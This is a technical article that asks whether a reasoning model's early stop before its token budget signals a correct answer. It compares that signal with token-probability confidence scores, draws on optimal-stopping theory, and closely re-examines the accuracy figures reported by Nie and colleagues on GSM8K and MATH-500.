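# Does an early stop in a language model's reasoning signal confidence? A comparison with token probabilities

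## What an early stop is and what a confidence signal must do

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and a trace can run from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Whoever runs the model normally sets a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the run may produce. The software running the model enforces this limit, and the model has no access to it unless someone includes it in the prompt. Some runs use up the budget, while in others the model ends its reasoning and answers well before reaching the limit. Such an early stop takes no extra work to observe, so it would be useful if it also showed that the answer is likely to be right.

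*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an early stop in a language model's reasoning signals confidence. The established way to estimate a model's confidence uses the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, which many users never see. Whether an early stop can replace or supplement those probabilities depends partly on what counts as a stop, which score we compare it with, and how we measure whether it works as a confidence signal.

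### How a run ends

Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba with downloadable weights, uses the usual output format. According to Qwen's *Quickstart*, the model writes its thinking between an opening and a closing marker. The closing marker is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, the end-of-thinking token. The answer follows, then another special token ends the turn.

Suppose a model is asked, "A box holds 12 pens. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left?" Its reasoning trace might read, "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens. She gives away 15, so 84 minus 15 is 69. Check: 69 plus 15 is 84." In this example, the trace takes 45 tokens, and the end-of-thinking token and the answer, "69 pens", bring the total to 50.

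With a budget of 200 tokens, the model stops by itself after using a quarter of them. This is a natural stop, and it is early by any sensible threshold.

With a budget of 15 tokens, the software cuts the run off, or truncates it, somewhere around "She gives away". The run then has no answer to grade, so its measured accuracy depends partly on the grading rule. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) counts a chain as wrong if it hits the limit before finishing its reasoning. Nie and colleagues search the cut-off text for a boxed result or a final-answer marker and, if they find neither, take the last number in it. For the pens problem, that rule returns 84, which is wrong. If the cut came at 30 tokens, just after "84 minus 15 is 69", the same rule would return 69 and the run would count as correct, although the model never answered.

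A forced exit starts from the same 15 tokens, but an outside rule ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Qwen documents a two-pass way of doing this. The software generates text up to the limit and checks for the end-of-thinking token. If the token is missing, the software appends a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, saying that the user's time is short and the solution must come now. It then adds the end-of-thinking token and lets the model continue. The method in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) adds only the token and then the words "Final Answer:". In the pen example, the model must now do the subtraction while answering, and it may well write 69 but could also write 84.

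In a forced exit, the operator decides where the end-of-thinking token goes, so its position carries no information about how sure the model was. A forced exit is easy to mistake for a natural stop because both leave a short trace, an end-of-thinking token and a tidy answer. Operators can also do the opposite, as in one of the experiments in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which keeps models reasoning past the point where they would have stopped.

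The difference between truncation and forced exit is large in practice. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares a plain cap of 512 tokens with a setting that ends the thinking at 512 tokens and leaves up to 1,500 more for the answer. For the model Qwen3-14B, the share of truncated runs fell by 53 to 97 percentage points across three tasks, and the share with a readable answer rose by 53 to 78 points. (The second setting also has a larger total allowance, so the forced ending can't take all the credit.)

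A truncated run may have needed only ten more tokens, or it may never have ended. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that, on a noticeable fraction of prompts, small thinking models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families never emitted the closing marker and kept reasoning indefinitely. Qwen warns against greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition. Nie and colleagues use greedy decoding in all their main experiments, so some of their truncated runs may be such loops.

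Nie and colleagues define "early" relative to a token budget $b$. They write $L$ for the number of tokens the model would produce without a cutoff, and call a stop natural if $L \le b$. Because $L$ includes the answer, a run that closes its trace but hits the limit halfway through "69 pens" counts as truncated. For measurement they use two slightly different thresholds, output shorter than $b$ and output shorter than 95% of $b$. At a budget of 512 tokens, the first selects 41.3% of runs and the second 37.4%.

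Either way, the label depends on the budget as much as on the model. Under the 95% rule, a run of 480 tokens is an early stop when the budget is 512 but not when it is 500, even if the text is identical. A run of 20,000 tokens is also an early stop when the budget is 32,768. Early stops are therefore equivalent to short traces only when the budget is fixed.

Users of commercial models can often tell a natural stop from truncation without seeing any probabilities. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents a field whose value is "end_turn" when the model completed its response and "max_tokens" when the response hit the limit. However, natural completion doesn't guarantee an answer. Anthropic also describes "end_turn" responses of two or three tokens with no content, typically after the model has received a tool's results.

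Models no longer always produce one trace followed by one answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, some of the company's models can produce visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, so a single response may contain several points at which reasoning ends. OpenAI also lets users choose an effort setting that guides how much the model thinks, so a short trace may reflect that choice.

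### Scores computed from token probabilities

At each position $i$ the network computes a real number, a logit $z_{i,v}$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i(v) = \frac{e^{z_{i,v}}}{\sum_u e^{z_{i,u}}}$$

Suppose the model is about to write the number in its answer about the pens, and its whole vocabulary is "69", "84" and "71", with logits 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A logit-based confidence score is any summary of such numbers, and the literature contains many such scores.

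The most direct score is the probability of the answer, 0.867 in this case. For an answer of several tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the score is the product of their probabilities, each conditioned on the question, the trace and the earlier answer tokens. The trace affects this score only by changing the final prediction.

To score the trace, one can take the mean log-probability of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that the model actually wrote:

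$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Dividing by $N$ is essential because the raw sum of negative log-probabilities largely measures length. *U-Space* (2026) reports an experiment that keeps a question and its answer fixed while adding more and more filler to the reasoning. The sum rises steadily, since every extra token adds a positive term. Comparing the raw sum with an early stop would therefore come close to comparing two measures of length.

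Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a given position, whichever token it then writes:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the three-word example has an entropy of 0.44, compared with 1.10 if all three words were equally likely. Real vocabularies have many thousands of entries, and software often returns only the top few, so Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, take the 20 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and average the entropy over the output. If the average is at or below a threshold, the system returns its current answer. Otherwise, the model does another round of reasoning. In much of the literature, "early stopping" means this kind of procedure. It is not a natural stop, because an outside rule based on token probabilities ends the reasoning.

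An average over a long trace can hide a bad patch. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look for the worst stretch. They define the confidence at a position from its $k$ most probable tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(k)$, average it over a sliding window $G$ of, say, 2,048 tokens, and keep the lowest average that occurs anywhere in the trace:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j), \qquad C_{\text{least}} = \min_{G}\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} C_i$$

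A higher $C_i$ indicates more confidence, even though negative log-probabilities usually measure surprise. When one token dominates, the runners-up have tiny probabilities, and the minus sign turns their very negative logarithms into large positive numbers. In the three-word example with $k=3$, $C_i$ is 2.14, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely words. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that $C_i$ measures how peaked the distribution is, not how likely the chosen token was. $C_i$ would therefore be the same whether the model drew "71" or "69".

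This score also depends on length. A longer trace contains more windows, and adding windows can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A 2,048-token window is also too long for the 512-token runs that produced the 99.0% figure Nie and colleagues report, so a comparison under tight token limits needs a smaller window or a different score.

Stated confidence is a third kind of confidence signal, besides stopping behaviour and token probabilities. It is the model's answer when the user asks how sure it is.

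### Measuring a confidence signal

Suppose we have 100 answers from one model. For each answer, we record whether the run was an early stop and a logit-based score, which takes only three values for simplicity. All the numbers are invented.

| Logit-based score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Early stops | Early stops correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
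| 0.40 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 89% | 40 | 37 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are correct, here 89%. The positive predictive value (PPV) of the early stop is the share of early-stopped answers that are correct, here 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points above the 89% expected from 40 answers picked at random, so a PPV means little without the base rate. The PPV also leaves out coverage. In the table, 52 of the 89 correct answers did not stop early, and a user who trusted only early stops would set them all aside.

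AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logit-based score in the table reaches 0.87, while the early stop, treated as a score with two values, reaches 0.57.

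A signal's AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. If a study pools answers to many questions, a signal can have a high AUROC merely because it separates easy questions from hard ones. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* compares correct and incorrect chains for the same problem, then averages the AUROC over all problems that have both. This is a harder test, and a signal can pass the pooled version and fail this one. The pooled figure is useful for deciding which questions to send to a human, while the within-problem figure is useful for choosing among several attempts at one question.

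Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of the answers with a score of 0.60, about 60% should be correct, and in the table all of them are. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into $M$ groups by score, takes the gap between average score and share correct in each group, and weights the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{M} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_g - \text{conf}_g\bigr|$$

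Here $n_g$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $g$, $\text{acc}_g$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}_g$ is their average score. For the table, the error is $0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.36$, so the score is badly calibrated even though it ranks answers well, at 0.87. Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair, unlike poor ranking. Relabeling 0.60 as 1.00, 0.50 as 0.90 and 0.40 as 0.60 removes the error on these answers without changing their ranking.

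Calibration applies to an early stop only once someone assigns it a probability, because the stop itself doesn't include one. For example, someone might claim that answers after an early stop are right 99% of the time. That claim can be checked in the same way as any other probability.

### The claim

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, which are grade-school maths questions. Under a limit of 512 tokens for the trace and answer together, 37.4% of runs stopped naturally, and 99.0% of those gave correct answers, compared with 31.8% of truncated runs. They call the natural stop a "free confidence oracle" that needs neither access to logits nor calibration.

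They also state formally that the PPV of the event $L \le b$ equals $\alpha_c(b)$. This is true by definition, since $\alpha_c(b)$ is their symbol for the accuracy of runs with $L \le b$, so only the measured value is informative. They interpret a stop well short of the budget as a sign that the model is nearly certain of its answer, though a model can be nearly certain and wrong. They add that "unlike logit-based confidence, this signal is purely behavioral". That describes what an observer needs in order to use the signal. It describes less well where the signal comes from, because the end-of-thinking token has a logit like every other token, and the model stops when the software picks that token.

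The gap between 99.0% and 31.8% does not settle whether the stop predicts correctness, because most of the truncated runs never reached an answer. A signal could perfectly separate finished runs from unfinished ones and still be useless for telling which of the model's answers are right. Testing for that requires comparing runs that finished early with runs that finished late.

In the invented table, an early stop adds nothing to token probabilities. Within each row, early-stopped answers are correct exactly as often as the others, and they beat the base rate overall only because early stops are more common in the top row. Evidence on real models has to come from studies that compute both signals on the same outputs, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) does with output length and sequence log-probability. Length may also explain some of the success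 of a logit-based score. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* checks for this with a length-removed AUROC, which subtracts the part of the score that the logarithm of chain length predicts and ranks the answers by what remains. Even a redundant stop signal could be useful to someone whose provider withholds token probabilities.

The 99.0% comes from one model on one set of problems, with one budget and greedy decoding. Nie and colleagues write it as $\alpha_c(b)$, a function of the budget, but it depends just as much on the model and the mix of questions. A user who changes any of these has no guarantee that the 99% will hold.

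## What probability theory says a stopping time can reveal

Nie and colleagues measured 99.0% at 512 tokens, which is one point on a curve. The rest of the curve depends on the lengths of the model's runs and their accuracy at each length.

### From accuracy at each length to PPV

As before, $L$ is the number of tokens a run would take without a cutoff. Write $f(t)$ for the share of runs with $L = t$, $F(b)$ for the share with $L \le b$, and $p(t)$ for the accuracy of runs that end at exactly $t$ tokens. The PPV of a natural stop at budget $b$ is then

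$$\text{PPV}(b) = \frac{\sum_{t \le b} p(t)\,f(t)}{F(b)} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(L) \mid L \le b\,\bigr]$$

Raising the budget from $b-1$ to $b$ adds only the runs of length $b$, so the change is

$$\text{PPV}(b) - \text{PPV}(b-1) = \frac{f(b)}{F(b)}\,\bigl(p(b) - \text{PPV}(b-1)\bigr)$$

PPV therefore falls whenever the newly added runs are less accurate than the average of those already included. As $b$ grows, every run that ever ends gets included, and PPV tends to the accuracy of all completed runs. (Runs stuck in a loop never count.)

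Take 1,000 invented runs, all of which finish within 8,000 tokens:

| Length in tokens | Runs | Correct | Accuracy in this bin | PPV with the budget at the top of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 300 | 294 | 98% | 98.0% |
| 501 to 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 86.8% |
| 2,001 to 8,000 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 86.4% |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85% in the last bin, yet PPV falls, because 85% is below the previous PPV of 86.8%. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), economists who study decision times, prove a related result in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, that if $p(t)$ falls throughout, so does the cumulative average. The table shows that the reverse doesn't hold. At a budget of 8,000, the natural stop selects every run, so its PPV is the base rate.

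PPV also understates how much less accurate later finishers are. At 2,000 tokens it is 86.8%, but the runs that finished between 500 and 2,000 tokens are right only 80% of the time. Readers can compute that figure from the PPV and the share of finished runs at each budget: $(0.8 \times 0.8675 - 0.3 \times 0.98)/0.5 = 0.80$.

The shape of $p(t)$ differs between real models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level maths problems, into ten groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy climbs to 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and drops to 44.4% in the longest. With that shape, PPV rises with the budget and then falls, so the shortest traces are not the most likely to be correct. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy is essentially flat, and a flat $p(t)$ makes PPV equal to the base rate at every budget.

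Nie and colleagues cap the output without telling the model, so neither $f(t)$ nor $p(t)$ depends on the cap. In their runs, "finished early" means only that the length was below a threshold. If a run ends at 300 tokens under a cap of 512, the 212 unused tokens had no effect on where it stopped.

The value of an early stop under a hidden cap therefore comes down to whether shorter runs are more accurate than longer ones.

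### Why stopping when sure need not favour quick answers

Under the standard mathematics of sequential evidence, an early stop doesn't imply that an answer is more likely to be right, even if the model stopped early because it became sure quickly and sure answers tend to be right.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is a method for choosing between two hypotheses by taking observations one at a time. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses a fixed upper or lower limit.

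Suppose a solver must choose between two answers that are equally plausible at first. Each piece of evidence independently favours the right answer with probability 0.6, and the solver stops when one answer is five pieces ahead. If that happens after $n$ pieces, the leader has $(n+5)/2$ of them and its rival $(n-5)/2$. The odds that the leader is right are

$$\frac{0.6^{(n+5)/2}\;0.4^{(n-5)/2}}{0.4^{(n+5)/2}\;0.6^{(n-5)/2}} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{5} \approx 7.6$$

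and $n$ has dropped out. The solver is right 88.4% of the time whether it stops after 5 pieces or 25. It stops only when it is sure enough, and for that very reason it is equally sure at every stop.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick human decisions, is the continuous version. The running total of evidence is

$$Z_t = \delta t + \sigma B_t$$

where the drift $\delta$ is the average strength of the evidence, $B_t$ is random noise (Brownian motion) and $\sigma$ sets its size. The process stops when $Z_t$ first reaches $+a(t)$ or $-a(t)$, and the boundary it hits determines the choice. With a positive drift, the upper boundary is the correct one, and the odds of a correct choice at time $t$ are $\exp(2\delta a(t)/\sigma^2)$. Time enters only through the boundary. From this, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of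 Choices* that accuracy rises, falls or stays constant over time exactly as the boundary does.

They also explain why a forced exit behaves differently from a natural stop. If someone outside stops the process at a time unrelated to the evidence, later choices are more accurate because they rest on more evidence. When the process stops itself, it stops early only if the early evidence happened to be lopsided, and this selection makes early choices more accurate. With constant boundaries the two effects cancel exactly, so accuracy doesn't depend on when the process stops. Accuracy can therefore rise with length when an experiment forces exits, even if it falls with length when the process stops naturally.

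Changing one assumption at a time in the solver example breaks the tie between quick and slow answers:

| Solver | Accuracy of a quick stop | Accuracy of a slow stop |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence always 60% reliable, no head start | 88.4% (5 pieces) | 88.4% (25 pieces) |
| Evidence 75% reliable on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 96.6% (5 pieces) | 90.5% (25 pieces) |
| Evidence 60% reliable, right answer starts three ahead in half the runs and three behind in the rest | 69.2% (2 pieces) | 87.7% (26 pieces) |

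In the second row, slow answers are less accurate because runs on questions with strong evidence tend to stop early. These questions account for 73% of the runs that stop after 5 pieces of evidence and 19% of those that stop after 25. Stopping time is therefore related to difficulty, but within either half of the questions it carries no information about correctness.

The third row gives the opposite result. A wrong answer that starts three ahead needs a net gain of only two to win, so the head start produces quick mistakes. Its effect mostly fades in runs that last long enough. The same might happen when a language model gets a trick question that resembles a familiar one, because it has a strong first guess and needs little text to settle on it.

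*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) uses reaction times to illustrate the effect of difficulty. With strong evidence, people in the example answer in 400 milliseconds on average and are wrong 5% of the time. With weak evidence, they take 600 milliseconds and are wrong 20% of the time. Within each condition, right and wrong answers are equally fast. But if the two conditions are equally common, wrong answers average 560 milliseconds and right ones 491, because most of the errors come from the slow condition.

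Ratcliff and McKoon report that people's errors are typically slower than their correct responses when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and usually faster when accuracy is high or the instructions stress speed. The direction of the relationship between response time and accuracy can therefore depend on the task and the instructions.

Boundaries that shrink over time also make slow answers less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues explain why shrinking them can be rational. Someone who has compared two options for a long time and found little difference can conclude that they are about equally good and that more thought isn't worth the effort. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* points out that varying evidence strength also makes slower answers less accurate, so this pattern alone doesn't show which mechanism is at work. The distinction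 matters when choosing among repeated attempts at one question, because stopping time helps there if boundaries shrink, but not if the pattern comes only from differences in difficulty between questions.

Differences in difficulty can make slow answers less accurate even when the boundary rises. Fudenberg and colleagues show that when drift is normally distributed across questions with mean zero and variance $s^2$, accuracy stays constant only if the boundary grows in proportion to $\sqrt{1/s^2 + t/\sigma^2}$. If the boundary grows more slowly, accuracy falls as answers take longer.

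An early stop should therefore be most informative when the questions vary widely in difficulty and the model's first guesses are rarely both strong and wrong. Each run must also require a similar amount of evidence before stopping. Fudenberg and colleagues mention studies in which people who answered a given task faster were less likely to be right, which their model predicts if impulsive people find thinking more burdensome. Pooling runs from different models or effort settings could likewise make shorter traces less likely to be right, because they would come disproportionately from whichever model or setting stops on less evidence.

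Context length may shift the stopping point. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that with a long input, the first candidate answer appeared 12.4% earlier in the trace than at baseline, while the part after that answer shrank by 36.1%. The trace therefore shortened proportionally more after the model had a candidate, when it would otherwise have done more checking. In drift-diffusion terms, this looks more like a lowered boundary than better evidence.

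### Where text generation differs

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict their model to two-choice decisions that involve a single stage of processing and take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. They give reasoning tasks as an example of what this excludes. The restriction may be too strict for the general idea, since *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that a drift-diffusion model with uncertain evaluations fit the timing and quality of professional chess moves, although chess players differ from language models in ways that matter here.

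The most serious problem is that a reasoning model working without tools gets no new information after the question, whereas each observation in Wald's test brings new information from outside. Each token the model writes also depends on the tokens before it, so ten sentences that agree with one another can be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. For example, if the model misreads "gives away 15 pens" as "buys 15 more", a later check of the arithmetic may confirm the wrong total.

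Length also depends on things other than doubt. A sum with forty terms takes more tokens than one with four, even if the model makes no mistakes and never hesitates. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) treats token counts as a measure of behaviour and notes that researchers dispute how those counts relate to the underlying computation. The study also found that, on the same visual puzzle, models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones, while humans' failed attempts were shorter. So even if the puzzles that take humans longer also produce longer traces, stopping early may not mean the same thing for humans and models.

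The intuitive argument fails even if we assume that the model stops optimally. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the penalty for taking longer can vary freely, optimal stopping puts essentially no restrictions on the pattern of times and choices. The theory can explain why early stops could be more, equally or less accurate than later ones, so finding out which is true requires measuring $p(t)$ for the model and questions in use.

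### Does an early stop imply near-zero entropy?

If an early stop meant near-certainty, as Nie and colleagues suggest, much of this could be bypassed. Let $A$ be the model's answer and $y_{1:t^*}$ the text up to the point $t^*$ where it stops. In their formal version, stopping at $t^* \ll b$ implies

$$H(A \mid y_{1:t^*}) \approx 0$$

The paper doesn't derive this claim, and the condition $t^* \ll b$ makes no difference in its set-up, because the cap doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The entropy that remains after a given text is the same whether the budget is 512 tokens or 50,000.

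The entropy is probably low in most cases. Once a trace ends with "84 minus 15 is 69", there is little doubt about what the model will write next. The same is true of a trace that ends with "74 minus 15 is 59" after a multiplication error. In both cases the model might put 99% of its probability on the number it has just derived and 1% on some other number, which gives an entropy of 0.056. The entropy measures only the uncertainty about what the model will answer, so it can be low even when the model's answer to the pens problem is wrong.

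More generally, suppose that after a given trace one answer has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The model's chance of being correct from this point is then at least $1-\varepsilon$ if that answer is right and at most $\varepsilon$ if it is wrong. Low entropy therefore implies that the chance is close to 0 or 1, but doesn't determine which.

Low entropy doesn't distinguish early stops from late ones. A 20,000-token trace that ends in a definite conclusion determines the answer as firmly as a 45-token trace. At most, low entropy can separate finished traces from truncated ones. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues report a PPV of 78.7% at 2,048 tokens, so by their interpretation the model was nearly certain of many wrong answers.

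A natural stop means only that the model generated the end-of-thinking token and later the end-of-turn token. It doesn't imply low entropy. The trace could end with two candidate answers still open, and the model could choose between them only when it generates the first token of the answer.

Experiments confirm that reasoning can raise a model's apparent certainty without making it more accurate. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to reason and answer repeatedly with all their earlier reasoning and answers in view. The log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round and almost zero after one more, meaning a probability near 100%, though the models weren't becoming more accurate. The set-up is extreme, but the paper argues that a single ordinary reasoning trace also pushes a model towards certainty, though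 less strongly.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were more confident when they reasoned before choosing an option, and that the increase was larger when the option was wrong. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), calibration got worse with deeper reasoning on questions that the models got wrong at every depth. If these results hold widely, the same level of certainty deserves less trust after a long trace than after a short one. An early stop could then be informative for a reason other than lower entropy.

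A more useful entropy comes from running the model several times on the same question. Suppose six of ten runs on the pens problem end in 69 and four in 84. Each finished trace has an entropy near zero, while the entropy of the ten answers is 0.67. In general, the uncertainty about the answer before the model starts is the sum of two parts:

$$H(A) = I(A;Y) + H(A \mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the whole trace, and all terms are for one fixed question. The mutual information $I(A;Y)$ is the part of the uncertainty about the answer that seeing the trace removes. If the trace determines the answer, the last term is about zero and nearly all the uncertainty is over which trace the model will write, so a single finished trace can't show it.

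*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured both kinds of signal. Entropy over several sampled answers worked well for every model family, with an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879. The log-probability of the answer token was unreliable. In a linear score combining six signals, its weight was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the four models that answered without reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight was +0.129 with reasoning switched off and −0.176 with it switched on. A negative weight doesn't prove that the log-probability would point the wrong way on its own, because the other five signals overlap with it. But it fits the paper's explanation that, after a chain of reasoning, this probability measures how firmly the chain has committed to an answer. Entropy requires several full runs per question, while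 an early stop is visible after one.

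## Accuracy of answers that finish within a tight token budget

Theory does not settle whether quick stops are more accurate than slow ones, so the question has to be tested. The most detailed figures for tight budgets come from Nie and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K as well as harder problems, other models and a mode without a reasoning trace. Across these tests, the PPV of a natural stop ranges from 63% or less to 100%.

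### The 67-point gap on GSM8K

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking runs stopped naturally, or about 493 of 1,319. An accuracy of 99.0% means that about 488 of them were right and 5 were wrong. Of the roughly 826 truncated runs, 31.8% were right, or about 263. The paper combines these figures in a decomposition:

$$\text{Acc}(b) = F_L(b)\,\alpha_c(b) + \bigl(1 - F_L(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t(b)$$

Here $F_L(b)$ is the share of runs that finish within budget $b$, $\alpha_c(b)$ is the accuracy of those runs, and $\alpha_t(b)$ is the accuracy of the truncated runs. At 512 tokens, the formula gives $0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 = 0.569$, which matches the observed accuracy of 56.9%. They have to match because the formula only splits the correct answers between finished and truncated runs.

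The formula makes a real prediction only if someone applies $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ from one token budget to another. Nie and colleagues did this for five non-mathematical tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and the values from 512 tokens predicted accuracy at 2,048 tokens to within 0.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, using values from 1,024 tokens to predict accuracy at 2,048 gave an error of about 12 points, because the accuracy of truncated runs rose from 17.8% to 36.5%.

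Most of the 67.2-point gap between 99.0% and 31.8% comes from runs that hadn't yet answered. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) classifies runs as correct, incorrect or unfinished, and treats the eventual correctness of unfinished runs as unknown. The GSM8K runs at 512 tokens were 37.0% correct, 0.4% incorrect and 62.6% unfinished.

The 31.8% therefore depends heavily on the rule for grading unfinished text. If truncated runs scored zero, as in the evaluations that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the same text from the same model would produce a gap of 99 points.

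Results with a larger budget suggest how the truncated runs would have done with more tokens. With 2,048 tokens, thinking mode gets 93.1% of the problems right, or about 1,228. Greedy decoding under a hidden cap should reproduce the 493 early runs exactly, including their 488 right answers. The other 740 right answers must then come from the 826 problems that ran out of tokens at 512, which gives those problems an accuracy of 89.6%. The larger budget therefore shrinks the accuracy gap between the two groups from 67 points to about 9.

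Truncation still explains some of the remaining gap, because 7.2% of runs hadn't finished at 2,048 tokens either. About 731 runs finished between the two budgets. Nie and colleagues don't report the accuracy of these runs, but their totals imply that it was between 88% and 100%, depending on how many of the 95 unfinished runs the grader marked as right. If the grader marked 31.8% of the unfinished runs right, as it did at 512 tokens, the later finishers would be about 97% accurate. Early finishers would then be wrong 1% of the time and later finishers 3%. That difference would be useful if it's real, but it is much smaller than the difference between 99.0% and 31.8%.

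The effect may not be real, because this estimate assumes that repeated runs produce the same text. Nie and colleagues found that two greedy runs disagreed on 29 of 200 MATH-500 problems. Thinking mode at 512 tokens also scored 56.9% on GSM8K in one run and 65.2% in another.

A larger token budget doesn't help every model. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a distilled model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) that finished 22 of 50 MATH-500 traces within 750 tokens but ran past 4,000 on 11. For that model, failure to stop early more often indicates real difficulty with the problem.

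*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) treats finishing under a token cap as a selection problem. A trial of 32 samples suggested that a cap of 6,144 tokens would truncate nothing, but 29% of samples hit it in the real run. The researchers did not score the rest because that pool was "selected for finishing fastest". The selection was largely between problems, since the cap cut off 3% of samples on the eight problems from the trial and 32% on the others. A user who trusts early stops relies on the same selection, which favours right answers, but many of the answers it selects may come from easy problems.

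### Three definitions of a stop and two accuracies

In addition to two length thresholds, Nie and colleagues define a stop by an explicit "Final answer" marker. Only about 80 of the GSM8K runs at 512 tokens (6.1%) met this third definition, and about 75 of those (93.8%) were right. So runs with a more explicit ending were less accurate.

The counts are also odd. If these 80 runs were a subset of the 493 natural stops, their five errors would be all that a 99.0% accuracy allows, and the other 413 answers would all have to be right. It seems more likely that the figures come from different runs or grading rules.

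The scarcity of markers also affects the 99.0% figure. According to the paper, accuracy at 512 tokens falls below 6% if the grader can't fall back on the last number in the output. The finished runs alone should contribute 37 points, so the grader must have used the last number for most finished answers. Nie and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that truncated traces rarely contain a readable answer, but it also reflects these finished answers. The grader reads the correct number if the answer to the earlier pens problem ends with "She has 69 pens left", but reads 84 if it ends with "She has 69 pens left out of 84".

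The paper's formal treatment of the signal gives two accuracies for nearly the same event: 99.0% for runs that finish within the budget ($L \le b$), and 96.3% for the 475 runs with outputs shorter than 95% of the budget. The paper's lower confidence bound is calculated from the second figure. Elsewhere, the paper reports 99.0% accuracy for the 95% rule, which it says selects 37.4% of runs, or 493 rather than 475. The 96.3% figure is also inconsistent with 475 runs, since 457 correct answers would give 96.2% and 458 would give 96.4%.

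The two accuracies correspond to error rates of 1.0% and 3.7%. Someone who accepts 10,000 early-stopped answers without checking them would let through 100 errors at the first rate and 370 at the second.

GSM8K contains too many flawed questions to establish a difference of this size. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in about 5% of its questions. If those were spread evenly, about 25 of the 493 early-stopped problems would be flawed, which is five times the number of answers marked wrong. Flawed problems may rarely lead to early stops, or the model may often match the answer key on them anyway. Either way, a few flawed problems could account for much of the difference between 96.3% and 99.0%.

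### Other budgets, questions and models

Nie and colleagues report, or give enough information to work out, the following figures for thinking mode across budgets, questions and models:

| Model and questions | Budget | Natural stops | Right after a stop | Right after truncation | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 1.4% (about 18 runs) | 100% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 37.4% (about 493) | 99.0% | 31.8% | 56.9% |
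| Qwen3-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | about 27% (about 320) | 95.0% | 27.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 1,024 | 0.2% (1) | 100% | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 17.8% (89) | 78.7% | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 200 GSM8K problems | 4,096 | 73.5% (147) | 98.0% | 58.5% | 87.5% |

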